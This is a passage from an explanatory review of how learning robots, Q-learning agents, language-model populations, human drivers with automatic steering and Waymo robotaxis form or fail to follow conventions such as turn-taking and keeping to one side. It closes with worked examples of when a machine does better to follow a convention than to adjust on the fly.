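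Those simulations still lasted 10,000 rounds, so the agents remained far slower than people. Fairness is also a poor measure of turn-taking here. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla assign a fairness of 1 to any pair in which nobody ever gets the better payoff, so two agents that tie in every round count as perfectly fair. They mention that some pairs did this, perhaps because the simulation ended too soon. Efficiency or surprisal would have distinguished these pairs from the ones that took turns.

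### Robots that predict their partner

The original robots do not represent their partner as an agent with plans. They treat the partner only as something to swerve around and as an influence on the last round's outcome. By Lewis's definition, even two robots that alternate perfectly lack a convention, because neither expects anything of the other. Freire and colleagues use a looser test and count a convention whenever both robots' probabilities stabilize. They think successful coordination of this kind may not need advanced social reasoning. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, likewise suggest that habit may sustain some conventions.

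The robots learn by habit, however, and they learn more slowly than people. Freire and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a robot must learn separately what to do after "high" and what to do after "low", while a person who thinks of taking turns can apply one rule to both. They propose adding a way for the robot to predict its partner.

Some of the same researchers tried this in a later paper, *Modeling Theory of Mind in Dyadic Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control* (Freire, Arsiwalla and colleagues, 2023). They compared the original kind of learner with three that predict. A "rational" agent predicts its partner's next move and automatically makes the best reply. A "predictive" agent also predicts that move but learns from experience how to respond. An "internal" agent tries to learn the partner's policy from the rewards the partner receives. Each played 1,000-round games against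 several opponents, mostly without real-time movement.

In the Battle of the Exes, an agent could predict its partner correctly and still do badly. Against the original learner, the predictive and internal agents earned the most and the rational agent the least. The original learner was quick to go for the better place. The rational agent correctly predicted this and kept giving way, because that was its best reply. A stubborn partner can exploit an agent that always gives way when it predicts that its partner won't.

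Tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its partner's last move, caused the opposite problem. In this game, a player who alternates coordinates perfectly with tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat is always one round behind. The original learner did best against it. The rational agent predicted wrongly almost half the time, because its opponent was reacting to the agent's own moves.

When the rational agent could watch the tit-for-tat agent move, its predictions recovered. In these later robots, unlike in the 2020 model, the lower layer sends an error signal to the upper layer if the sensors show the partner heading somewhere unexpected. The upper layer can then choose again before the round ends. With this correction, the pair settled into a stable pattern. Here, being able to adjust within a round helped to produce regularity across rounds, whereas in canalization that ability removes the need for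 such regularity.

The 2023 paper also compares its agents with Hawkins and Goldstone's players. The predictive and internal agents came closest to human stability, and the original learner was among the furthest away. The comparison is not quite fair to the 2020 model, because the 2023 paper reports keeping the earlier settings but uses a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.40. The agents also resembled people only when they played against a greedy opponent that always went for the better place. Against that opponent, an agent becomes predictable as soon as it learns to give way. The people in the experiment, by contrast, had to reach an arrangement with someone who was also still working out what to do.

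## Do learning programs and language models form conventions of their own?

Freire and colleagues' robots played in pairs and had a reflex that kept them apart. Simple learning programs without that reflex can take turns less often than programs that act at random, especially in larger groups. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, have had more success. Groups of them can agree on an arbitrary name, but pairs often fail to coordinate when the two players prefer different outcomes.

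### The Honey-Jar Game

*The Coordination Gap* studies groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 agents in the Honey-Jar Game, in which bear cubs start two steps from a jar of honey. At each moment, every cub can see where the others are and either takes a step or stays put. The round ends when at least one cub reaches the jar. A cub that arrives alone gets 100 points. If some but not all of the cubs arrive together, each of them gets a small share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything.

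The game grew out of the Battle of the Exes, but a cub that gives way gets nothing, whereas an ex who gives way still gets the worse coffee. With two cubs, one that gives way gets no more in that round than it would from a tie. If they had to choose without seeing each other's move, the earlier formula for the mixed equilibrium, *a* / (*a* + *b*), would equal 1 because *b* is 0, so both would always go for the jar. With more than two cubs, a cub even gets more by joining a partial tie than by staying out. A cub has reason to hold back only if that gets it a turn later.

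Like Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's agents, these learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Some saw only the current positions, while others also knew who had won the last round. Training lasted from 1,000 rounds for two agents to 385,281 for ten.

The paper's main score covers every run of n consecutive rounds, where n is the number of agents. The score is 1 if each agent wins exactly once in every run, and it falls when agents tie or the same agent wins repeatedly. The table shows the results for agents that knew the last winner.

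| Agents | Turn-taking score after learning | Score from random play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Learning made turn-taking worse in groups of every size. The score rose early in training, when the agents still made many random moves, and fell as they made fewer. Replacing the Q-learning table with a neural network did not help in a group of three, the only case the researchers tried.

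They suggest several reasons. An agent that gives way gets its reward only several rounds later, so it is hard to learn that giving way was worthwhile. The other agents are changing their behaviour at the same time, and none of them can signal whose turn it is.

### Why did the fairness scores look good?

In the groups of five, the lowest-earning agent earned 96% as much as the highest-earning one, although the turn-taking score was 74% below that of random play. Total earnings can be nearly equal even when turn-taking is poor, because they leave out the order of wins. If one of two agents wins the first 50 rounds and the other wins the next 50, their equal totals give them a perfect fairness score. But their turn-taking score is only about 0.26, compared with 0.63 for two agents who settle each round by tossing a coin and never tie.

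The fairness scores in *The Coordination Gap* also leave out agents that never earn anything. If two agents in a group of ten share all the wins and the other eight get nothing, the fairness score is still perfect. Even two agents moving at random score 0.97 for fairness and collect 82% of the available points.

The paper's most striking figure, a score 92% below that of random play, comes from a stricter measure that gives more weight to rounds with a single winner. It applies to groups of ten agents that did not know who had won the last round. Groups of ten that did know scored only 9.5% below random play on the same measure. According to the paper, even the agents without this information could have represented perfect rotation, but this seems to be a mistake. Every round starts from the same positions, so agents with fixed rules and no memory would produce the same result every time.

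The agents failed to share the jar by taking turns, but they may still have settled into a stable, unfair routine. If one of two agents won every round, the pair would score 0.25 for turn-taking, not far below the learners' 0.32, yet the winner would be predictable. Hawkins and Goldstone's surprisal measure would distinguish this kind of dominance from disorder.

### Can language models agree on a name?

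In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested groups of 24 copies of the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Centola and Baronchelli's payments to people had the same two-to-one ratio of gain to loss. The prompt gave each agent a record of its last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

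The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama model (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1). With every model, the group came to agree on a single letter. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds of play across the group. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents mostly kept a letter after it succeeded and switched after a failure. In one test with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents did the first 99.4% of the time and the second 97.3% of the time. This rule works less well for two agents that keep meeting each other. If one picks Q and the other M, both switch and fail again, like two pedestrians who keep stepping into each other's way as they try to pass.

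The Llama 3.1 agents had no significant preference between Q and M in their first choice. But the choice rates that Ashery and colleagues measured imply that, after two failures like these, the pair would match on M about 47% of the time and on Q about 7%. A preference that was undetectable in a single agent's first choice can therefore appear once agents have a history, which helps explain why some letters win more often than others.

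Such a convention can also be fragile. After a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added stubborn agents that always picked the other one. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, one stubborn agent (2%) could overturn agreement on the weaker letter, while one Llama 2 group changed only when 67% of its members were stubborn. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents, which is hard to reconcile with Lewis's idea that each alternative would sustain itself if everyone expected it.

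### What happens when the players want different things?

In the naming game, both players benefit equally from any match. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players also need to match, but each prefers a different option. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that language models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises their results, GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round of the Battle of the Sexes, whereas people typically settle into taking turns.

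GPT-4 coordinated significantly better when the prompt first asked it to predict the other player's move. People who played against this version were also more likely to think their partner was human.

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had models play the same kind of game for ten rounds, with payoffs of 10 and 7 for a match and nothing otherwise. All the models matched more often as the game went on. By the end, pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents matched almost every time and GPT-4o pairs did moderately well. Mistral Large pairs still often failed, and Llama 3.1 405B pairs remained largely uncoordinated.

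These averages cover both agents that the prompts described as cooperative and agents described as selfish, and coordination fell sharply when selfish agents were involved. The published results also show only whether the two choices matched, so we cannot tell whether successful pairs took turns or one player always gave way.

A third version lets the players see each other move. In *VS-BENCH*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed a red player and a blue player on a five-by-five grid with one red block and one blue block. If both stood on the red block, the red player got 2 points and the blue player got 1. If both stood on the blue block, the blue player got 2 and the red player got 1. If they stood on different blocks, they got nothing. Xu and colleagues scaled the results so that random play scored 0 and a reference player scored 100.

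| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| People (average) | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.8 |
| o3 | 16.7 |
| Best of the other 13 models | 13.6 |

Misreading the pictures does not explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 without its reasoning mode correctly identified 91% of the objects and positions, more than any other model, but scored only 2.5. Failing to predict the partner does not fully explain the gap either, since o3 correctly predicted the other player's next move 62% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing.

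Xu and colleagues also tried giving models a rule. In one version, the prompt told them to go to whichever block was nearest to both players, regardless of its colour. In another, it told them to go only to their own colour. With the first rule o3 earned an average of 13.1 points, and with the second it earned 0.3. (The table's headings name other games, but the order of the columns and the size of the scores fit this one.)

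The nearest-block rule is like the earlier coffee cart example: in both, chance decides who benefits each time. The models could apparently follow such a convention when given one, but they seldom found an effective one themselves.

### Alternating is not the same as taking turns

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones might do better, but there is less evidence from 2026. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), agents based on Alibaba's Qwen and IBM's Granite models played four repeated games. 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents switched actions after every round, which at first glance suggests they had mastered turn-taking.

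But in many pairs, both agents switched to the same action at the same time. In one of the games, Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would prefer the other to shovel, but they could take turns. In 583 of 600 Qwen pairs, both agents alternated perfectly, but in 514 of those pairs they both shovelled in one round and both rested in the next. Only 69 pairs, or about 12%, took turns, with one agent shovelling while the other rested. For Granite, the figure was 107 out of 599, or about 18%.

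The agents also alternated in Harmony, a game in which each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. Alternating serves no purpose there, so the habit probably did not come from an attempt to share. If two exes alternated in step, their behaviour would be perfectly predictable, but they would meet at the better shop one day and the worse shop the next, and would never get any coffee.

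### Has anyone raised the stakes?

*The Coordination Gap* includes one fairly clean test with learning programs, which compared two rules for rewarding agents that arrived at the jar together. In a group of five, for example, each agent in a partial tie got 20 points under one rule and 4 under the other. If two arrived together, the group lost 60 of the 100 available points under the first rule and 92 under the second. The test thus changed the loss from failed coordination while keeping the payoff gap between a sole winner and everyone else at 100 points.

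Changing the rule made almost no difference to turn-taking. For agents that knew the last winner, the turn-taking score in groups of five was 0.062 under the first rule and 0.063 under the second, and the difference was similarly small in the other groups. This is slight evidence against the idea that higher stakes are enough to produce a convention. However, under both rules these agents took turns less than they would have by playing at random, so the experiment cannot show whether higher stakes strengthen turn-taking in agents that are able to learn it.

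The language-model studies provide less evidence about stakes. Ashery and colleagues kept the reward at 100 and the penalty at 50 throughout, and left unequal payoffs to future work. The grid game also had only one set of payoffs. Akata and colleagues compared different games, which does not isolate the effect of raising the stakes within one game. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) pairs Q-learning agents with simulated people who weigh losses more heavily than gains, but its Battle of the Sexes uses only one set of payoffs, 3 and 2.

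Buscemi and colleagues did vary payoffs, but only in the prisoner's dilemma. In one comparison, they raised the penalty for mutual defection from 6 to 8 and left the others unchanged, and all four models cooperated more on average. So language models can respond to the size of a penalty in their instructions, even if the penalty has no real consequences. But the prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination game, and more cooperation does not necessarily mean that players rely on a convention.

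Danger may also make models more cautious. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes an earlier study in which vehicle agents based on language models developed social norms and behaved more conservatively when they might collide. This caution does not show that the agents relied more on a shared rule, because slowing down is sensible whenever a crash seems likely.

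According to *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), earlier work left several questions open, including how sensitive language models are to changed incentives within a fixed game. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested whether language models rely more on a stable convention when they lose more by failing to coordinate.

Such a test would be easy to run in the naming game. An experimenter could raise the penalty for a mismatch from 50 points to 500 and leave the reward alone, and both players would still earn the same amount. The agents already repeat almost every success and switch after almost every failure, so a larger penalty could do little to change their next choice. Better measures would be how long the group takes to agree and how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn the agreement. Making the same change in the Battle of the Sexes would show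 whether a conflict of interest weakens the effect, as it did among Parravano and Poulsen's students.

### New conventions and borrowed ones

When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, the group always settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it overwhelmingly. Parravano and Poulsen's students also favoured A, which was a focal point for them. The models probably picked up this preference from text people wrote, so their agreement on A is weak evidence that machines can create a convention.

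The agents' agreement on M over Q is better evidence, since they had no clear preference at the start. The groups also reached agreement when the researchers replaced the letters with random six-character strings, which are unlikely to have any meaning in human culture. These agreements seem to have formed through the agents' own interactions.

In well-known games, it is harder to tell whether a model has formed a convention or is recalling one from its training data. When Buscemi and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a story about survivors of a plane crash, the models still recognised it when asked. A model that takes turns in the Battle of the Sexes might also be drawing on descriptions of the game in its training data. This would not make its behaviour less useful to a human partner, and it might even help, because people often come to the game with the idea of taking turns.

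Conventions that machines form among themselves offer no such advantage. The agents in the naming game were all copies of one model, and the favoured letters differed between models. A group that has settled on M will fail at first with a newcomer who uses Q, whether a person or a different model. Ashery and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

In the choosing-sides game, if driving programs learned only by meeting copies of themselves, they could settle on the left as easily as on the right, and would pass each other safely either way. We couldn't tell from their perfect record what would happen on a road where people already keep right.

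## What happens when machines join people in traffic?

Engineers can program driverless cars to keep right, so the cars don't need to discover which side of the road to use. But people on the road also give way, take turns and wave each other through, and even simple safety equipment can change how they do this. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested how automatic braking and steering affected pairs of human drivers.

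### A driving game with automatic steering

Two players each drove a small robot car in a laboratory over the internet, watching through the car's camera. The cars faced each other at opposite ends of a single road, and each player tried to reach the other end. Pairs stayed together for 10 rounds. Each player could earn up to $1.50 per round, with less for longer drives and nothing after 30 seconds. A player could give way by leaving the road, which cut the car's speed by 75%. If neither player gave way, the cars crashed.

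This is the game of chicken. Let *b* be the value of a clear run and *c* the loss from swerving. The table shows your payoff.

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight** | 0 | *b* |
| **You swerve** | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

One group of pairs drove with only a warning when the cars got close. In a second group, which had autobraking, a car also stopped once at a fixed distance from the other. In a third, which had autosteering, a car swerved off the road at the last moment if the driver had not. A fourth group had both autobraking and autosteering. Half of the pairs in each group could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

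The next table shows the share of rounds in which players were taking turns giving way. Each figure comes from 150 rounds played by 15 pairs.

| Equipment | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Autosteering eliminated turn-taking. Among pairs without messages, it also reduced the share of rounds in which just one player gave way from 34.6% to 4.7%. Autobraking raised that share to 48.6%, probably because the stop gave each player time to see what the other was doing.

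The payoffs explain much of this. With autosteering, two players who both go straight each get *b* − *c*\* instead of 0, where *c*\* is the cost of the automatic swerve. If *c*\* is no larger than *c*, going straight is at least as good as swerving whatever the other driver does. This isn't quite the prisoner's dilemma that Shirado and colleagues call it, because two players who both swerve do no better than two who both go straight.

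Players with autosteering also had little financial reason to miss turn-taking. Among pairs who could send messages, they earned an average of 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for unaided players, and they earned more than even the pairs who took turns. The extra money did not make them more satisfied with their partners, but players were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them.

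### Did a lower cost of failure weaken the convention?

This experiment comes close to the missing test described earlier, which would vary the pair's loss from failing to coordinate while keeping the payoff gap fixed. When both players go straight, an unaided pair earns 2*b* − *c* less than if one had given way. With automatic steering, the pair earns only 2*c*\* − *c* less. The gap between the better and worse share is *c* in both cases.

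The pairs with both kinds of equipment are the better comparison. Their cars stopped, slowed down and then swerved, so *c*\* was larger than *c*. Each player still did better by giving way to someone who was going straight, and a pair could earn the most by taking turns. They faced much the same coordination problem as unaided drivers, except that a standoff delayed them instead of causing a head-on crash. With messages available, they took turns in 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% for unaided pairs. We would expect this if people form conventions to avoid serious failures.

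But without messages, the figure was 5.3% for both groups. The equipment also made players less likely to communicate. Unaided players sent a message 42.3% of the time when they could, compared with 17.7% for players with both kinds of equipment. So the lower stakes may have mattered mainly because they gave people less reason to talk. Having a machine make the final decision could also have made people less inclined to cooperate, whatever the stakes.

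When players did take turns, one of them usually started by slowing down and leaving the road early, so the other had time to notice and carry on. If the first player approached at high speed, the other expected a crash and swerved too, so the first player's yielding was wasted. Messages then helped get the other player to return the favour in the next round. With autosteering, players drove faster and often passed each other before they could read a message.

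Shirado and colleagues also switched autosteering off after five rounds for one group of 15 pairs. These pairs did not give way significantly more often afterwards, which the researchers interpreted as a lasting effect on how people treat each other. But five rounds is a short time to start taking turns, and the pairs might have recovered in a longer game.

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 120 pairs, compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. People communicated and reciprocated more with physical cars, but autosteering outweighed this effect. Experiments on a screen may therefore understate how readily people take turns in real traffic.

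### Why did robotaxis drive past school buses?

In those experiments, a person always drove the other car. Waymo runs driverless taxis, so other road users have to coordinate with software.

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Children cross the road expecting traffic to wait, so a driver who breaks the rule endangers them. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concludes that similar incidents had probably happened before.

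NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had the convention of stopping for school buses as a rule, but they also had a rule to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which included school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus, so the second rule took priority and the car drove on.

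Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November so that they would stay put, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Violations continued after the update, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes this violation, which happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

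This time a person misread the situation. The car had already done what the rule required, and waiting longer would have delayed it only briefly, if at all. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the danger to children had not made human drivers follow the rule either.

By late January, cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 23 violations by Waymo cars, according to Education Week (2026). School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked the company not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

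In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The update could still have made incidents less frequent, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year had passed since. If there had been two incidents a month before the update and one a month afterwards, three-quarters of them would still have come afterwards. Judging the update requires monthly rates, adjusted for school holidays and the number of cars on the road.

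Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and not every violation leads to a citation.

### What happened when the traffic lights went out?

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. By convention, drivers treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn.

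Waymo's cars could follow it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. As the power cut continued into the evening, so many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Local News Matters reports that over 1,500 cars became inoperable.

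A small shortage of assistants can cause long delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they answer 40 a minute. If cars send 50 requests a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes. In normal traffic, with perhaps 10 requests a minute, the same assistants could keep up.

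So the cars were built to follow the convention and generally recognised the situation, but some failed to adjust in the moment. Asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution for a single car, but it removed a main advantage of conventions, that people can all follow them at once without consulting anyone. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some of the stranded robotaxis blocked one another, which is hard to sort out if the system treats each car separately.

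The disruption also affected emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told state regulators that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

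Waymo has since changed the system so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, which lets cars cross dark junctions without sending a request first, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Only another large power cut would properly test this change. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded again after fireworks on 4 July 2026, but that was in heavy traffic, and some of them ran out of charge.

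### When police replace the usual rules

Police officers sometimes direct traffic in ways that override signs and signals. On California freeways, a patrol car may zigzag slowly across all lanes with its lights on, to hold traffic back while workers clear the road ahead. In autumn 2026, a Waymo car tried to overtake one of these rolling roadblocks and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

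The car may have lacked the convention, but it also failed to adjust to an unfamiliar signal, as people often can. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan knew nothing about rolling roadblocks before meeting one, but remembers slowing down and staying behind the police car. People can often work out what an unfamiliar signal means by asking why someone would make it, as players of the banana-and-scorpion game did with a token.

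Waymo cars also entered closed freeway lanes in 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt. The cars seem to have failed to recognise that the lanes were closed, and Waymo has not yet found a lasting remedy. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways nationwide, which prevents further incidents there without improving the cars' ability to recognise a closed lane.

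A separate recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had been following the officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that an instruction to wait still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. The car apparently did not, so it misread the situation. The macaques described earlier made a similar mistake when a barrier hid their partner's hand. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

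Ordinary merging can be just as hard to program, because often nobody has the authority to say who goes first. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes how drivers negotiate partly through movement. One edges forward, the other slows or doesn't, and each reacts to what the other does. An automated car that is too cautious or too aggressive can annoy people or lead them to misunderstand it. According to the paper, researchers still lack basic knowledge of how these exchanges work between people, so engineers have no well-tested human model to copy. In Shirado and colleagues' game, giving way worked only when players did it early and slowly, which suggests that the timing of a car's yielding can matter as much as whether it yields.

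### Why can't incident reports settle the question of stakes?

Robotaxis have broken rules where a mistake could kill a child, and have stalled at junctions where the usual result was a traffic jam. The reports of these incidents do not support the conclusion that machines handle fixed rules worse when more is at stake, or that they improvise badly when less is at stake.

The stakes affect which failures people record. Austin's school buses carry cameras because passing a stopped bus is dangerous, and the district sends the recordings to the police. Nobody collects similar evidence about a robotaxi that hesitates too long before merging. Even if a car made both mistakes equally often, we would hear far more about it passing school buses.

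The reports also rarely include how many times a car met the same situation and handled it correctly. At two million miles a week, the 12 school-bus citations in autumn 2025 come to about one for every 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, so we can't use this rate to work out how often a car failed when it met one. For the power cut, Waymo has given the number of dark junctions its cars crossed, but not the number where they got stuck.

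In the school-bus case, the cars' behaviour changed without any change in the stakes. Passing a stopped bus was equally dangerous before and after the software release of August 2025, yet Waymo says the fault appeared only afterwards. The cars' overall safety record does not show how well they coordinate, either. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes, but a car can avoid crashing because other people brake for it or drive around it.

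Stakes may still influence the cars indirectly, through their engineers. Waymo says it introduced confirmation requests at dark junctions "out of an abundance of caution", so the fear of a serious crash contributed to the traffic jams. To measure this influence, a company could compare how often cars running the same version of its software break two rules, as a share of all the times each rule applies. The cars would need to recognise both rules equally well, but one rule would protect people from serious injury and the other would only prevent delay. If the cars broke the first rule less often, the most likely reason would be that the engineers had spent more time on it.

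## How should a machine choose between a convention and on-the-fly adjustment?

Freire and colleagues built their two-layer robots to explain how people form conventions, but they also suggested that such models could later control machines that live among people. Such a machine would have a fast layer that adjusts to people from moment to moment and a slower layer that holds shared rules, such as which side to pass on. If Hawkins and Goldstone are right about people, a designer might also make the machine rely more on its rules when failing to coordinate would do more harm.

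The case for having both layers is reasonably good, since the simulated robots tied far more often when either was switched off. The case for relying on rules when the stakes are high is weaker, because those robots made up their own arrangements with partners who were also learning. A delivery robot or driverless car usually arrives somewhere that people already have a convention, so its main risk is following the wrong one.

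### How sure does the machine need to be?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine fails to coordinate in 5% of encounters when it adjusts on the fly. It fails in 0.1% if it follows the convention that the people around it use, and in 50% if it follows a different one. If *p* is the probability that it has the right convention, following that convention fails on average in a fraction

0.001 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*)

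of encounters. This is less than 0.05 only if *p* is above 0.45 / 0.499, or about 90%. A machine that is 80% sure would fail in about 10% of encounters by following the convention, twice as often as by adjusting.

The amount of harm a failure causes doesn't change this threshold. If every failure causes harm *L*, both options' failure rates are multiplied by *L*, which cancels out. A robot that might bruise someone and a lorry that might kill someone need the same confidence if their failure rates are the same. At 80% confidence, greater potential harm is a reason to adjust rather than follow the rule.

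A machine should follow a convention only if it is likely enough to be the right one, and that threshold depends on how often each option fails. If the machine moves so fast that adjusting fails 30% of the time, the threshold is only about 40%. The threshold also depends on how bad the failures are. A machine that follows the wrong convention may hit someone at full speed, while one that is adjusting has probably slowed down. If failures under the wrong convention are ten times as bad as the rest, the threshold is 99%.

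The more a failure costs, the more it is worth spending to become surer. Suppose everyone in a town keeps to the same side, but the machine doesn't know which side, so it adjusts to each person it meets. Finding out would cut its failures from 5% of encounters to 0.1%. That is worth up to 49 cents per encounter if a failure costs $10, and up to $490 if a failure costs $10,000. The same reasoning applies to slowing down, fitting a better sensor or signalling more clearly, which can all prevent failures without the machine having to guess a rule.

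### Will the person coming the other way follow the rule?

Driverless cars can rely on lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws, while robots on walkways have to work with informal customs that people rarely write down. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *ACME* to explain why they collected recordings of robots among pedestrians at eight sites in five countries. They note that people prefer to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India. A robot that always moves to the same side would therefore follow the custom in some countries and get in people's way in others.

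Knowing which country it is in isn't enough for a robot on a pavement, because some people don't follow the local custom. In the corridor experiment described earlier, people passed on the right 81% of the time. Suppose 81% of the people a robot meets will keep right, and the robot always keeps right without watching them. With the failure rates above, it fails in 0.1% of encounters with those people and 50% of encounters with everyone else, or 9.6% overall. That is nearly twice the failure rate it would have by adjusting, even though it is right about the local custom.

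So the 90% threshold applies to what the next person will do, not to whether a custom exists. On a road, the custom usually predicts what the next driver will do, because almost every driver keeps to the legal side. On a pavement, the robot should treat the custom as a first guess and keep watching.

Engineers have several ways to give a robot such a guess. According to *SoGuDiff* (2026), they usually add a penalty for breaking the custom to the total that the robot tries to minimise when it plans a path, and they set the size of the penalty by hand or work it out from human demonstrations. *Look Further* (2026) describes a planner that puts a lopsided penalty zone around each person, so that the robot incurs a smaller penalty by passing on the customary side. The 2025 survey *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* gives two older examples: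 Johnson and Kuipers built a robot wheelchair that learned to keep right by observing pedestrians, and Chen and colleagues rewarded a robot for passing on the customary side.

When a collision would do more harm, an engineer should raise the robot's penalty for collisions rather than its penalty for breaking a custom. Suppose a robot's planner assigns a penalty of 10 points for passing on the wrong side and 1,000 for a collision. The robot will break the custom whenever doing so lowers the chance of a collision by more than 1 percentage point. Now the robot moves to a hospital, where a collision would do more harm. An engineer who misapplies the idea that high stakes call for more reliance on rules might raise the penalty for breaking the custom to 100. The robot would then accept up to 10 percentage points of extra collision risk to stay on the customary side. If the engineer raised the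 collision penalty instead, the robot would keep to the custom where that prevents collisions and depart from it where it doesn't.

### Learning the local rule by watching

Machines that practise only with copies of themselves can end up with a rule that nobody else uses. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) separately trained 20 groups of ten programs to drive around a grid. Each program gained 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting another program. Some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right, and a driver moved into a group with the other convention did badly.

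Their remedy was to let a new driver practise in simulation as before, while also training it to match a small sample of the existing group's actions. Twenty actions, two from each member, were enough for it to learn to drive on the group's side of the road. A driver trained only to copy those 20 actions was not competent. Practice taught the new driver to reach destinations without hitting anything, which it could do on either side, and the sample showed it which side the group used.

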